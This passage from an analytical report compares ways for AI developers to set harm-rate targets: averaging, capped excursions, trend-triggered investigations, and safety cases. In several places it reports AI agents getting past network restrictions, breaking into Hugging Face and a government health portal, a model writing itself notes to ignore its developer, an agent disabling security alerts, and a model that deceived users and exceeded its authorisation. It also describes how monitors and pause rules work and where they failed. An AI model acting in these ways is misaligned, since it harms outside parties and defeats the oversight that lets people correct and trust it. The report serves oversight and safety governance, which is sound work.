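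| Harms in the two-week spike | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Harms in the year | 4,500 | 6,000 |
| Yearly average per million | 0.87 | 1.15 |
| Meets the target? | Yes | No |
| Extra harms because of the spike | 1,900 | 1,840 |

A supporter of averaging can fairly say that the verdicts are right, since the first developer harmed 1,500 fewer people over the year. But the first developer's faulty update did slightly more damage than the second's, and it would count as acceptable under the rule. With better testing or a smaller initial release, the first developer might have caught the fault that harmed those 1,900 people, and a good record in the other 50 weeks is no reason to ignore it.

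The average also permits much sharper spikes. With a normal rate of 0.5 per million, the developer could stay at ten per million for 19 days and still meet its target. Alternatively, it could have a single day at about 180 per million, with about 2,600 people harmed.

Averaging over all users can hide harm, just as averaging over time can. Suppose the faulty update affects only conversations in one language, which make up 5% of the total. For the overall rate to reach ten per million, the rate in that language has to be about 190 per million. Speakers of that language would have a yearly average of almost eight per million, while the developer would report an overall average of 0.87. The developer can avoid this by calculating the average separately for each large group of users, although each group's sample will be smaller and its rate less certain.

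Averaging can also delay the point at which a developer misses its target. If the window is a calendar year and the spike comes in the first two weeks of January, the developer with the normal rate of 0.8 does not pass its yearly limit of 5,200 harms until the middle of October. Until then, it can truthfully say that it has not missed its target.

A rolling window, which always covers the latest 52 weeks, shows a breach much sooner. If the spike follows a year at 0.8, the total passes 5,200 about eight days into the spike. But the two bad weeks stay in the window, so the average remains above the target for almost a year after the developer has fixed the fault. If the rule required a freeze or restriction for as long as the average was too high, that measure would mostly apply after the original problem had been corrected.

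A shorter window reduces both delays but can turn an acceptable average into a serious breach. The developer with the normal rate of 0.5 meets its target over a year, but over four weeks that include the whole spike it averages 5.25 per million, more than five times the target. So a harm-rate target means little unless the developer states the window in advance. In the other safety-critical industries that Behrens and Özcan reviewed, government agencies commonly define the acceptable level of risk, whereas AI developers mostly govern themselves and so would usually choose their own window.

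### Caps on height, duration and total excess

A supporter of averaging can answer these objections by keeping the average and limiting each excursion. The nuclear formula provides a way to do this. For a harm rate it becomes:

extra harms = (rate during the excursion − normal rate) × exposure during the excursion

The nuclear figures are also a rough guide to how strict to be. In the 2011 guide, the cap on a single outage, one in a million, is a hundredth of the yearly reference value for core damage. The equivalent cap here would be a hundredth of 5,200 harms, or 52, though this is only an analogy because the NRC did not derive its cap as a percentage. The spike from 0.5 to ten per million causes about 136 extra harms a day and would reach that cap in around nine hours. Even the tenfold allowance for one-time extensions, 520 extra harms, would run out on the fourth day.

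The stricter cap would be very hard to enforce with the reviewers' current sample. They see one conversation in 50, so 52 extra harms would add about one case to their sample, which could easily be due to chance, while 520 would add about ten. The developer could set the cap at 520 or check many more conversations whenever it changed the system.

Suppose it chooses 520 and adopts these rules:

- The rate must not exceed five per million in any week.
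- It must return to one per million or below within four weeks.
- No excursion may cause more than 520 extra harms, counted from the normal rate.
- The yearly average must still be at or below one per million.

If the normal rate is 0.5 per million, one week at five per million causes 450 extra harms and is acceptable. Three weeks at three per million cause 750 and break the third rule, although the rate never exceeds five and the excursion is short enough. Five weeks at 1.2 per million cause only 350 but break the second rule, which matters because a small excess that lasts for weeks may be the system's new normal rate. The yearly average limits how often the developer can repeat acceptable excursions. Six separate weeks at five per million would bring the year's total to 5,300.

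With these caps, the developer has a target that works as an average and a limit above it. If an excursion reaches a cap, the developer must take remedial action at once, as it would under a strict limit. The developer can also borrow the idea of compensating measures and allow planned excursions only when such measures are in place. When replacing a safeguard, for example, it could first release the change to a small share of users and have people review more of the risky conversations.

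Supporters of a strict limit will object that a cap of 520 extra harms amounts to permission to cause them, and may doubt that developers would use it honestly. The objection is partly right, but a target of one per million already allows 5,200 harms a year. For harms that happen every week at that scale, capped averaging counts the victims more accurately than a rule about single weeks, and still detects spikes like the one in the example. It doesn't protect against a catastrophe, because a single event can exceed every cap before anyone can act.

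### Whether anyone has proposed this for AI

The capped average described here combines rules from other industries. None of the AI researchers and developers whose work comes closest to it has published this position. Campos and colleagues want developers to stay within a risk "budget" at all times, and xAI's current framework has no rule on excursions.

Wisakanto and colleagues borrow a way to estimate risks directly from nuclear risk assessment. They recommend rough bands, such as orders of magnitude, for the likelihood and severity of events with little or no history. Counts of common harms could support a cap like the NRC's, but estimates in bands that wide could not, because a rate could double or triple and stay in the same band.

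Ziosi and colleagues describe the use of established risk management and safety engineering in frontier AI as still "comparatively limited". A less prominent proposal for averaged harm rates with capped excursions may exist, but a developer adopting such a target today would still have to take its numbers from reactors, factories and web services, and justify them for AI.

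## The view that a worsening trend should first bring an investigation

A strict limit and a capped average both compare the harm rate with a fixed figure, so the rate can climb for months without exceeding either. A trend trigger responds to the rise itself, and on this view the developer must then investigate before changing anything.

### The case for finding out first

Suppose a milder and more common harm than those in the earlier examples has a target of 100 cases per million conversations. The rate is normally about 60 per million, so reviewers who check 2 million conversations a week find about 120 cases. Over eight weeks, the weekly count climbs steadily to 156, or 78 per million. The developer is still well within its target, but at that pace the rate will exceed the target in about ten more weeks.

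A worsening trend can have several causes. The newest model version may give worse replies, or users may have found a method that gets past a safeguard just as well on the previous version. More people may be bringing the assistant problems it handles badly. Or an update to the classifier that detects harmful conversations may have made it flag more harmless ones. Going back to the previous model version helps only if the new version caused the trend. Otherwise the harm continues while the developer believes it has fixed the problem.

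The response an alarm requires also affects how sensitive the trigger can be. If every alarm forced a rollback, the developer would set the trigger high to avoid false alarms and would learn of real rises late. If an alarm takes a few days of analysts' time, the developer can tolerate many false alarms and catch a rise early. This is probably the best argument for the view, though it depends on investigations being quick.

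Hasty remedies can also destroy evidence. If the developer replaces the model, tightens a filter and retrains the classifier in the same week, and the rate then falls, nobody can tell which change worked.

No AI developer or researcher seems to have made the full case for this view. Gomez and colleagues come closest on the trigger for an investigation, and OpenAI comes closest on the investigation itself. Aviation, medical devices and nuclear power have working rules of this kind.

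### What rules for single incidents miss

Gomez and colleagues asked whether the criteria for escalating AI incidents detect the incidents they are meant to catch. From 27 candidates in existing rules for AI, health, finance, cybersecurity and other fields, they derived eight criteria and arranged them as a sequence of questions:

1. Was AI a cause of the incident?
2. Does an existing legal exclusion, for example for military uses, apply?
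3. Is it one of the few types that call for immediate escalation, such as the theft of model weights?
4. Does it share a root cause with other recent incidents, so that assessors should judge them together?
5. What kind of harm occurred, and was it severe or catastrophic (level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale)?
6. Does containing it require international coordination?
7. Does permanent damage in one country affect others?
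8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness in other systems or countries?

Each incident is assigned one of three outcomes. "Escalate" means that it needs international coordination, "alert" means that other countries should receive information or help, and "discard" means that no international response is necessary. The researchers applied the sequence to ten incidents, asking at each step what evidence would have been available at the time. They then varied the details to see when the outcome changed.

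| Outcome | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate | Espionage by Chinese-linked hackers using Anthropic's Claude Code; sexualised deepfakes that users made with Grok; psychological harm from chatbots; a Russian influence campaign with AI-generated news; a network of websites that planted propaganda in AI training data |
| Alert | A platform for AI agents that left its database exposed; a coding agent that publicly targeted a software maintainer who had rejected its work |
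| Discard | An alleged ricin plot in which nobody confirmed a role for AI; military targeting systems; OpenAI's alleged failure to alert the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting |

The criteria worked reliably for events, such as the espionage, that had a clear beginning, were severe by themselves and had an identifiable link to AI. They worked less well for harm that accumulates. A single non-consensual image made with Grok might rate only level 2 or 3, but users produced about 6,700 an hour at the peak. With psychological harm, assessors can't tell from one conversation whether the person would have come to harm without the chatbot.

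Both cases reached "escalate" only because the question about root causes allowed assessors to judge many small harms together. Gomez and colleagues report that neither case reached level 4 in any single category of harm when they applied the scale's own descriptions. Each scored level 3 in several categories, and the scale has no way to add these up. The result is therefore shaky, since assessors relied more on their own judgement than on the criteria to decide that the total was severe.

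The EU's AI Act and California's frontier AI law both assess incidents one at a time, whereas EU rules require banks and other financial firms to add together IT incidents with the same root cause. But even adding incidents together would miss the mild, continuous harms that Gomez and colleagues call *standing conditions*, because these do not divide into separate incidents. Such harms would keep a trigger firing permanently.

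### Tolerance-based monitoring

Their answer is to react to changes in the harm, and they set out three steps. Developers would first agree on categories, because OpenAI's signs of psychosis or mania and Anthropic's disempowerment potential overlap without matching. They would then measure continuously instead of publishing occasional snapshots. Only after that would anyone set tolerances, with three kinds of reportable event:

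- a spike above the baseline, such as 180 cases in one week when the sample usually contains 120;
- a sustained increase over a defined period, such as the climb from 120 to 156;
- a threshold crossing in a specific category, such as cases that involve self-harm passing a set number while the total stays the same.

The order matters because a trigger depends on definitions, and definitions depend on data that someone holds. If developers skip the first two steps, each will in effect choose its own baseline, and nobody will check whether the baselines are comparable. A usable baseline also needs many recorded events. Only developers have the conversations, and Gomez and colleagues note that those who can see the hazard have the least institutional incentive to report it, which they take as an argument for mandatory reporting.

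The evidence for the problem is stronger than the evidence for the proposed solution. Ten incidents, assessed by judgement, are enough to show that a rule for single events can miss continuous harm. But the researchers did not run their three proposed triggers on any data, so the false alarm rate and the detection delay are unknown. One of the financial precedents they cite is also closer to a limit than to a trend trigger, because the Bank of England requires firms to set the point at which disruption to a service becomes intolerable. In their other example, which fits better, payment firms compare fraud losses with a baseline and escalate when losses exceed a tolerance.

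Gomez and colleagues want these events to lead to a report, but they do not argue that a developer should find the cause before changing its system. That part of the view has to come from industries where a worsening figure already triggers an investigation.

### Alert levels in aviation

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air transport, explains how to set alert levels in its *Safety Management Manual*, Doc 9859. An airline or a national regulator takes the monthly rates of some kind of incident over the previous year and calculates their mean and their standard deviation, which measures how much the rate usually varies from month to month. It then draws lines at one, two and three standard deviations above the mean. In the manual's third edition, of 2013, an alert occurs in the current year if:

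- any one month is above the three-deviation line,
- two months in a row are above the two-deviation line, or
- three months in a row are above the one-deviation line.

The organisation that tracks the indicator should then analyse the source and root cause of the abnormal rate and take any necessary action. The manual sets no deadline in days for this. The fourth edition (2018) keeps the method and suggests that higher lines can correspond to more senior managers and more urgent action.

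The same rule works with weekly counts. In the example of the milder harm, suppose the previous year's mean was 120 cases and the standard deviation was 12, which puts the lines at 132, 144 and 156. If the count rises by 4.5 a week, it passes the lowest line in the third week and stays above it through the fifth, when the alert fires. The rate is then about 71 per million, well below the target of 100. A rule that looked only for a single extreme week would not have fired in any of the eight weeks. Whether such patterns can be told from chance when there are few cases is a separate problem.

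The method can miss a slow rise over several years, because each year's alert lines are calculated from the previous year's data and the rise becomes part of the baseline. In this example, a rate that grew by 8% a year would stay within one standard deviation of the previous year's mean but double in nine years. The third edition's worked example counters this by also setting a target 5% below the previous year's average. An AI developer could get the same protection by keeping its target fixed. The alert lines also sit further from the mean after a noisy year, so an organisation with erratic results gets a more lenient trigger.

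### Trend reports for medical devices

EU law can require medical device manufacturers to report a worsening trend even when none of the individual incidents has to be reported. Article 88 of the 2017 Medical Device Regulation covers incidents that are not serious and expected side-effects. The manufacturer must report a statistically significant increase in their frequency or severity to the authorities if the increase could significantly affect the balance of benefit and risk and could expose people to unacceptable danger. The increase is measured against the frequency or severity that the manufacturer foresaw in the device's documentation.

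The manufacturer has to write its statistical method and observation period into a surveillance plan in advance. This prevents it from choosing a convenient test after seeing the data, though it can still choose an insensitive one at the start. National authorities may assess a trend report themselves and order the manufacturer to take measures.

Article 88 sets no fixed number of days for the report. Article 87, which covers serious incidents, generally gives manufacturers 15 days, but ten if someone has died or suffered an unexpected serious decline in health, and two if there is a serious threat to public health. Manufacturers therefore report serious cases individually and quickly, and mild ones only when their trend worsens. An AI developer could divide its harms in the same way, which would remove much of the disagreement between supporters of a strict limit and supporters of a trend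 trigger.

### Graded indicators for reactors

Since 2000, the NRC has graded American reactors with a set of performance indicators in its Reactor Oversight Process. Operators send in the figures about three weeks after each quarter ends, and each indicator is rated green, white, yellow or red. One indicator is the number of unplanned emergency shutdowns per 7,000 hours of operation, averaged over four quarters. It turns white above 3, yellow above 6 and red above 25. A reactor that ran for 8,000 hours with three shutdowns scores 2.6, so its indicator is green. A fourth shutdown would raise the score to 3.5 and turn the indicator white.

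For a white indicator, the operator must find the cause and correct it, and NRC inspectors make an additional visit to check that it has done so. They normally visit once the operator reports that it is ready, rather than on a fixed date. If more indicators turn white or any turn a worse colour, the inspections become broader and more senior NRC officials take charge. At the worst level, the NRC does not permit the plant to operate.

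The NRC set the boundary between green and white according to how reactors across the industry normally performed, so a white result means a plant's performance is unusual. It based the boundaries for yellow and red on estimated danger. Yellow begins at an increase in core damage frequency of one in 100,000 per year, and red at one in 10,000 per year. An AI developer could use its own history to set the level that starts an investigation, but would need an estimate of harm to set the level that requires remedial action.

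In all three industries, the first alert leads to questions or a report but does not by itself force a change to the aircraft, device or reactor. Only the reactor rules routinely require an outsider to check that the operator has found the cause, and none of the three industries sets a fixed deadline for finding it.

### OpenAI's flags and deadlines

Among AI developers, OpenAI describes the practice closest to a rule that a worsening trend triggers an investigation. In an account of how it measures alignment, OpenAI writes that it tracks "misalignment flags across training steps" during reinforcement learning, when a model learns from rewards for its actions. A flag marks behaviour that departs from the model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints. When the flags change, OpenAI can investigate how training is contributing to the behaviour. It also uses the flags to help decide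 whether to continue, modify or pause the run. OpenAI gives no figure for how large a rise must be to prompt an investigation, and the flags track model behaviour during training, not the number of people harmed.

In September 2026 OpenAI added deadlines. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* covers the tracking, investigation and disclosure of such behaviour. Any employee can flag a case. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, investigators then assess what happened, what is still unknown, whether it affected anyone outside the company and whether to publish it. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, describe three tracks:

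| Track | Deadline for publication |
|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Six business days |
| Minor investigation | 12 business days |
| Larger investigation, mostly for complex cases involving third parties | None fixed |

OpenAI may issue a first notice before an investigation is complete. An employee can appeal to senior leadership if the reviewers decline to publish their case. Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the company was acting voluntarily because the industry had no common disclosure standard.

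These deadlines apply to single cases and have nothing to do with a rising rate. They govern when OpenAI publishes, not when it fixes anything. OpenAI cautions that its first six reports do not show how often misalignment occurs. It could publish every case on time and still not notice that cases were becoming more common.

### From an alert to a cause

A developer that receives an alert can begin with the checks that take the least effort, because each may explain part of the rise. In the example, the observed rate rose from 60 to 78 per million, so investigators have an increase of 18 per million to explain.

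Investigators should first check whether the harm rate rose only because of a change in the data. If an app update keeps users in one long conversation where they used to start several, the number of conversations falls and the harm rate per conversation rises, even though the same number of people are harmed. A change in how the developer samples conversations could also raise the rate.

The investigators next check the classifier. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for software developers, explains that a flag means an agent's actions need review and does not establish that the agent disobeyed its instructions. The investigators can run the old and new versions of the classifier on the same conversations and ask people to check the flagged ones without telling them which period they come from. If the old version wrongly flagged 10 harmless conversations per million and the new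 one wrongly flags 20, the change in classifier accounts for 10 of the 18.

Errors can also hide a rise. In September 2026 an OpenAI agent in training got past network restrictions and reached an outside chatbot. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* describes how OpenAI's review then found earlier cases. In some alerts, an agent's requests had gone out but it had failed to get the information it was looking for, and OpenAI had taken that failure to mean that the agent had not reached the outside service. An investigation that checked only for false alarms would have missed these errors.

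After the investigators remove the false flags, the rate still shows a rise from 50 to 58 per million. They then check the mix of users. Suppose 10% of conversations used to be about relationships and had 230 cases per million, while all others had 30. If relationship conversations grow to 12% of the total, the overall rate rises from 50 to 54 with no change in the model.

OpenAI acknowledges that changing users and tasks make models hard to compare. One of its methods is to have different models continue a fixed set of real conversations from the same point, with identifying details removed. Because the users' side is identical, a difference in the results suggests a difference between the models. The method is less reliable for agents, because another model has to simulate the replies of the software they use, and an agent that detects the simulation may behave differently.

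When a shift in the mix of conversations raises the harm rate, the extra harm is still real. With 100 million conversations a week, four more cases per million means 400 more cases a week. But the remedy is to improve how the assistant handles conversations about relationships, since undoing the latest update would not help.

That leaves four per million, and the investigators try to locate them by comparing model versions, languages, topics and dates. If they all come from one language with 5% of the traffic, the rate in that language has risen by 80 per million. The ordinary sample contains only about 100,000 conversations a week in that language, so reviewers should sample more of them. OpenAI similarly has AI judges look for conversations in which the user's mood deteriorates, check whether ChatGPT's behaviour might explain it, and group the results by theme. It treats a worsening mood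 as a reason to look more closely and does not train the model to improve users' moods.

Timing alone can't establish the cause of a worsening trend, such as the rise that Sharma and colleagues found, which coincided with the release of two Claude models. A developer can test a suspected update by running the same conversations with and without it. Reading individual cases also helps. One of OpenAI's agents disabled security alerts because it took a user's instruction not to send Slack messages to cover monitoring notifications as well. A count would include this case as one more flag, but reading it in full shows that the agent misunderstood an instruction, which suggests where to strengthen the safeguards.

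An investigation only works if the records survive. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI now recommends storing agents' transcripts so that nobody can alter them.

Finally, the developer decides how to respond to each cause. Of the 18 per million, ten were false flags, four came from the mix of topics, and four came from a fault in one language. The developer should correct the classifier and its past figures, add a safeguard for conversations about relationships, and repair or withdraw the update in the affected language. Withdrawing the update for everyone at the first alert would have removed at most four of the 18.

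### Investigation as a way to postpone action

Critics can answer that a developer will always find another question to ask. An investigation is easier than a rollback and looks responsible, but the harm continues in the meantime. OpenAI's record partly supports them.

ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* quotes OpenAI as conceding that it had "often waited until we could collate several instances into one report". Its new deadlines address that delay for simple cases but not for the most serious ones. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026), that incident would have gone into the track for large investigations, which has no fixed timetable. Complex cases take longer, but a developer could also classify a case as complex to gain time.

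In another case, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government health portal on 18 June 2026. Mediafax reports that OpenAI discovered this on 11 August and informed the Australian government on 10 September. No rule about investigations would have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI discovered the access, but OpenAI then knew about it for 30 days before informing the government.

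One remedy is to set a deadline that runs from when the developer becomes aware of a problem, regardless of what it has learned since. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI does this for reports to the authorities. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, the code, which OpenAI has signed, gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. But reporting a problem, like investigating it, may leave the system unchanged.

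A stronger rule requires the developer to take a default action at the deadline unless the investigators have found a reason not to. OpenAI has adopted such a rule for security alerts. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) explains that likely violations of critical security boundaries go to safety, security and research teams. If they can't determine within 30 minutes that an alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The rule covers reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

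The September incident shows how such a rule can fall short even when detection is fast. According to Mediafax, the monitors raised an alert about 15 minutes after the agent reached the chatbot, and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the run stopped only after about two and a half hours. The 30-minute rule may not have applied, because it depends on how serious an alert appears, and OpenAI found that its monitors had not given all such cases the expected severity. OpenAI revised its procedures, and its guidelines of 29 September recommend a system that can pause a run automatically. Those guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so they would not help with a rising harm rate in a product already in use.

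For a slow rise like the one in the example, the deadline could be two weeks instead of 30 minutes. If the investigators had not explained the rise by then, the developer would have to apply a measure it had chosen in advance, such as a stricter safeguard for the topics or languages where cases were increasing. Someone outside the product team could extend the deadline once, but only with a temporary safeguard in place. To prevent investigators from simply blaming chance, the rule could require them to record the result of each check and reopen the case if the count was still above the alert level a month later.

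A default action will sometimes be the wrong remedy. In the example, more than half the rise came from the classifier, and an investigation that ran out of time might have led to unnecessary restrictions. The developer should therefore choose a default that is narrow and easy to reverse. Supporters of a strict limit might reply that the developer could then apply such a default on the first day, and for a severe harm they would be right. OpenAI acted first after the Hugging Face breach, pausing the riskier uses of its models on its research computers and assessing each one before allowing it to resume. With a mild harm that is still below its target, a two-week wait does less damage and gives the developer a chance to choose the right remedy.

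Before release, the default is that a model nobody approves stays unreleased. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review that a model must pass before each new stage. thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that GPT-6.1 Astra deceived users more than its predecessor and more often exceeded what they had authorised. OpenAI did not release it. Further investigation at that stage delayed a product and left users with the existing one. Once a model is in use, the same delay leaves the faulty version running, so the developer has to set rules beforehand for when the investigation must end and what happens by default if nobody has decided.

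## The view that observed harm rates should not steer the decision

Strict limits, capped averages and trend triggers all start from a harm rate that the developer has measured. Another view is that the developer should not base its decision on this rate, because it leaves out too much of the harm and stays at zero for a catastrophe until one happens. On this view, the developer should act on what its systems can do and how well its safeguards hold.

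No AI researcher or developer seems to have defended this whole position. Its parts come from work on incident reporting and risk management, and several of the people who contributed them also want better counts of harm.

### Harm the developer can't see

A developer sees conversations, but much of the harm happens elsewhere, such as in a hospital or at a company whose software the model helped someone attack. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that the signs of an incident may lie with cloud providers, partner companies or the makers of apps built on the model. No single organisation sees them all. The paper cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Those were service incidents, which engineers actively watch for, so monitors may well miss a larger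 share of the harm to users.

Harm can also build up over many conversations. Ziosi and colleagues describe a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025. Over months of separate chats, ChatGPT had given him harmful advice and mentioned suicide 1,275 times. A reviewer who drew one of those chats at random would have seen only a small part of this.

A developer can be slow to notice a problem even inside its own systems. Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI* reports that on 18 July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model wrote instructions into its own working notes, including one to ignore the developer's messages. OpenAI discovered this 22 days later.

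A constant undercount would matter less because the trend would still be right, but the share of harm that a developer sees can change. Suppose the assistant causes 100 serious harms in 100 million conversations a week, all in the developer's own app, and the developer learns of half of them, so it observes 0.5 per million. A year later, half of the 100 million weekly conversations take place in other companies' products, where the developer learns of only one case in ten. The true rate has risen by half, to 1.5 per million, with 75 harms in the app and 75 elsewhere. The developer now learns of about 45 harms, so the observed rate has fallen by a tenth, to 0.45 per million.

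Public records don't fill the gap. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites Stanford's AI Index, which recorded 149 AI incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. It calls such figures severe underestimates, because companies have commercial reasons not to report incidents and the law requires reports only above a high threshold. Ziosi and colleagues add that voluntary databases may favour incidents that attract attention over those that are most likely or most severe. The yearly totals also don't account for how much people used AI. If they used it more than 2.4 times as much in 2025 as in 2023, recorded incidents became rarer relative to use.

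### Counts that depend on the definition

Even a developer that saw everything would have to decide what to count. Sidhu and colleagues show that existing definitions of an incident differ. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, includes cases where harm nearly occurred, while the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the EU's AI Act require actual harm. California's law also covers a model deceiving its developer to get round its controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, even if nobody was hurt.

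Sidhu and colleagues also leave open whether a failure that recurs is one incident or many. The answer can decide whether a developer has met its target. Suppose a faulty update makes the assistant give 500 users the wrong dose of a medicine in one week. Forty of them follow the advice and fall ill, and three of those die. With 100 million conversations that week, the harm rate depends on the unit:

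| What the developer counts | Number | Rate per million |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty updates | 1 | 0.01 |
| Deaths | 3 | 0.03 |
| Illnesses | 40 | 0.4 |
| Dangerous answers | 500 | 5 |

Against a target of one per million, the developer has either had a good week or exceeded the target fivefold.

Senior safety and alignment leaders at OpenAI currently decide whether a reported case of misaligned behaviour needs further investigation, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. OpenAI plans to work with other developers, outside researchers, standards bodies and regulators to develop more objective criteria for disclosure.

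### Records that belong to an older model

A harm rate describes models that people have already used, but the decision is often about the next one. When OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, thezvi noted that its predecessor was less than a month old. At that pace, a yearly average would mix the records of several models and include nothing about the one awaiting release.

The record of observed harm may be no guide to catastrophic harm. Ziosi and colleagues compare past AI incidents to past returns in financial markets, which may not indicate future ones, and loss of control has no relevant history. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports a related argument by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its abilities far exceeded what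 people can understand. If so, years of harmless use of weaker systems would provide little evidence about the safety of a much stronger one.

### Acting on capability

A capability threshold lets a developer act on a test result before anyone is harmed. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined that its Astra model might have critical cybersecurity capabilities. The company then extended its 30-minute rule for security alerts to all use of Astra with tools, Help Net Security reports.

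Developers differ in what they do when a model reaches a threshold. Ziosi and colleagues found that Meta used thresholds to trigger a halt to a release or project, while each threshold at Anthropic and OpenAI triggered stricter safeguards. Under Google DeepMind's policy, as quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans*, governance bodies review and approve a response plan when a model reaches an alert threshold.

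Altman and Brockman want the whole industry to share such limits. They propose requiring developers to show that they have adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass a set level of capability. OpenAI favours basing these levels on tests that include perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text.

But capability scores also depend on who measures them. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and doesn't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published values come from its internal code, and outsiders can't verify them.

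### Near misses and safeguard failures

A *leading indicator* is a measure that tends to worsen before harm does. One example is the number of near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not.

Suppose an assistant receives 10,000 dangerous requests a week. A first safeguard lets 5% of them through, and a second stops 98% of the rest. Each week the second safeguard stops 490 requests, which it records as near misses, and ten get a harmful answer. If the first safeguard weakens and lets 10% through, there are 980 near misses and 20 harmful answers. Reviewers who read one conversation in 50 would find a harmful answer about once every two and a half weeks instead of once every five, a change they could easily overlook. The jump in near misses would show up in the second safeguard's log within days, and a rule that started an investigation at 700 near misses a week would catch it.

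Sidhu and colleagues note that mature high-risk industries track near misses systematically, but that no such system is widely used for AI. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assesses official incident reporting partly on whether it covers near misses. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends simple reporting channels, protection for people who escalate a concern, and set routines for turning reports into new tests or policies. It also suggests introducing faults into realistic work to see whether the wider system detects them and recovers.

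A developer has to decide how early a near miss begins. thezvi would count an incident from the moment a model intends or attempts something misaligned, even if a safeguard stops it or the model gives up for strategic reasons. He criticises OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026 for leaving this out. Attempts are worth counting because a failed escape shows that training did not make the model safe, and a weaker safeguard may not stop the next attempt.

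### How a safety case handles a surprise

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used them, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) presents them as one way for developers to explain why they think their systems are safe enough. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, who cannot meet it by pointing to a lack of recorded harm.

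A simple safety case for a training run might claim that the run will not harm anyone outside the company, for three reasons:

- The model rarely attempts unauthorised actions.
- It has no route to the internet.
- Monitors would detect an escape, and staff would stop the run before it did damage.

Suppose an agent gets through a gap in the network restrictions and reaches an outside chatbot, as one of OpenAI's did in September 2026. One such event among millions of agent actions might be well within any target rate, but it disproves the safety case's claim that the model has no route to the internet. The developer can no longer rely on the safety case until it has closed the gap, looked for others and reconsidered how much the remaining reasons can support.

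OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Under the guidelines, which thezvi outlines, staff write dissents before anything has gone wrong, imagining how the run could fail. The developer records the remaining risks, and the research lead, head of safety and chief scientist sign off. After a misalignment incident, the developer escalates it according to severity and investigates its root cause and how it was discovered, then writes a postmortem and discloses the incident publicly. The developer must also be able to pause the run and return to an earlier version.

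OpenAI had already revised its assumptions in this way after its agents broke into Hugging Face. It concluded that sandboxes, the closed environments in which it runs its models, should not be its only means of containing highly capable ones. It now monitors most uses of its frontier models, inside and outside the company, and believes that frontier training should take place without live internet access. It also has teams of its strongest models try to break out, to find gaps before models in training do. By November 2026 it had added safety cases to its process.

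OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. thezvi doubts that even the full list of guidelines would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. Ziosi and colleagues object more generally that engineers designed safety cases for mature technology, and that a safety case may create a false sense of safety because it cannot rule out risks that nobody has identified. A developer can use a safety case to work out what a surprise means for its argument, but the safety case may not make surprises less likely.

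### Acceptance criteria and unstable baselines

To decide whether a system is safe enough, a developer needs a criterion for how much risk to accept. Ziosi and colleagues cite the British nuclear industry, where a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Between these limits, the usual principle is to reduce the risk as far as reasonably practicable.

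The capability thresholds that most AI developers use instead can show that harm is possible, but they often give little indication of how likely it is where the system will be used, so it is hard to judge how much protection is enough. Ziosi and colleagues also find that developers often omit the safety margin that the EU's code of practice calls for. It is unclear how developers should combine separate risks into a judgment of the whole model, or whether a single unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable.

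Many developers look instead at *marginal risk*, the difference between a model's risk and some baseline. European transport regulation uses a similar test, under which a new system must not be riskier than the existing state of the art. AI developers don't agree on the baseline, which may be human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or a competitor's.

Ziosi and colleagues, like Raman and colleagues, warn that total risk can rise gradually when the baseline moves with each release, a "boiling frog" effect that competition could speed up. Suppose two developers alternate releases, and each accepts up to 10% more risk than the other's latest model poses. After eight releases, these increases could more than double the initial risk.

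This evidence only partly supports the case against harm rates. Ziosi and colleagues agree that incident records are unrepresentative, but they object to capability thresholds because these are too weakly connected to harm. They list as an open problem how to tie acceptance criteria to harms more meaningfully, which a fixed harm-rate target does.

### Why harm rates are still needed

People who defend using harm rates can concede that counting is useless for catastrophes and still insist on counting moderate, frequent harms. Anthropic's and OpenAI's studies of real conversations found signs of potential harm or distress often enough to count them.

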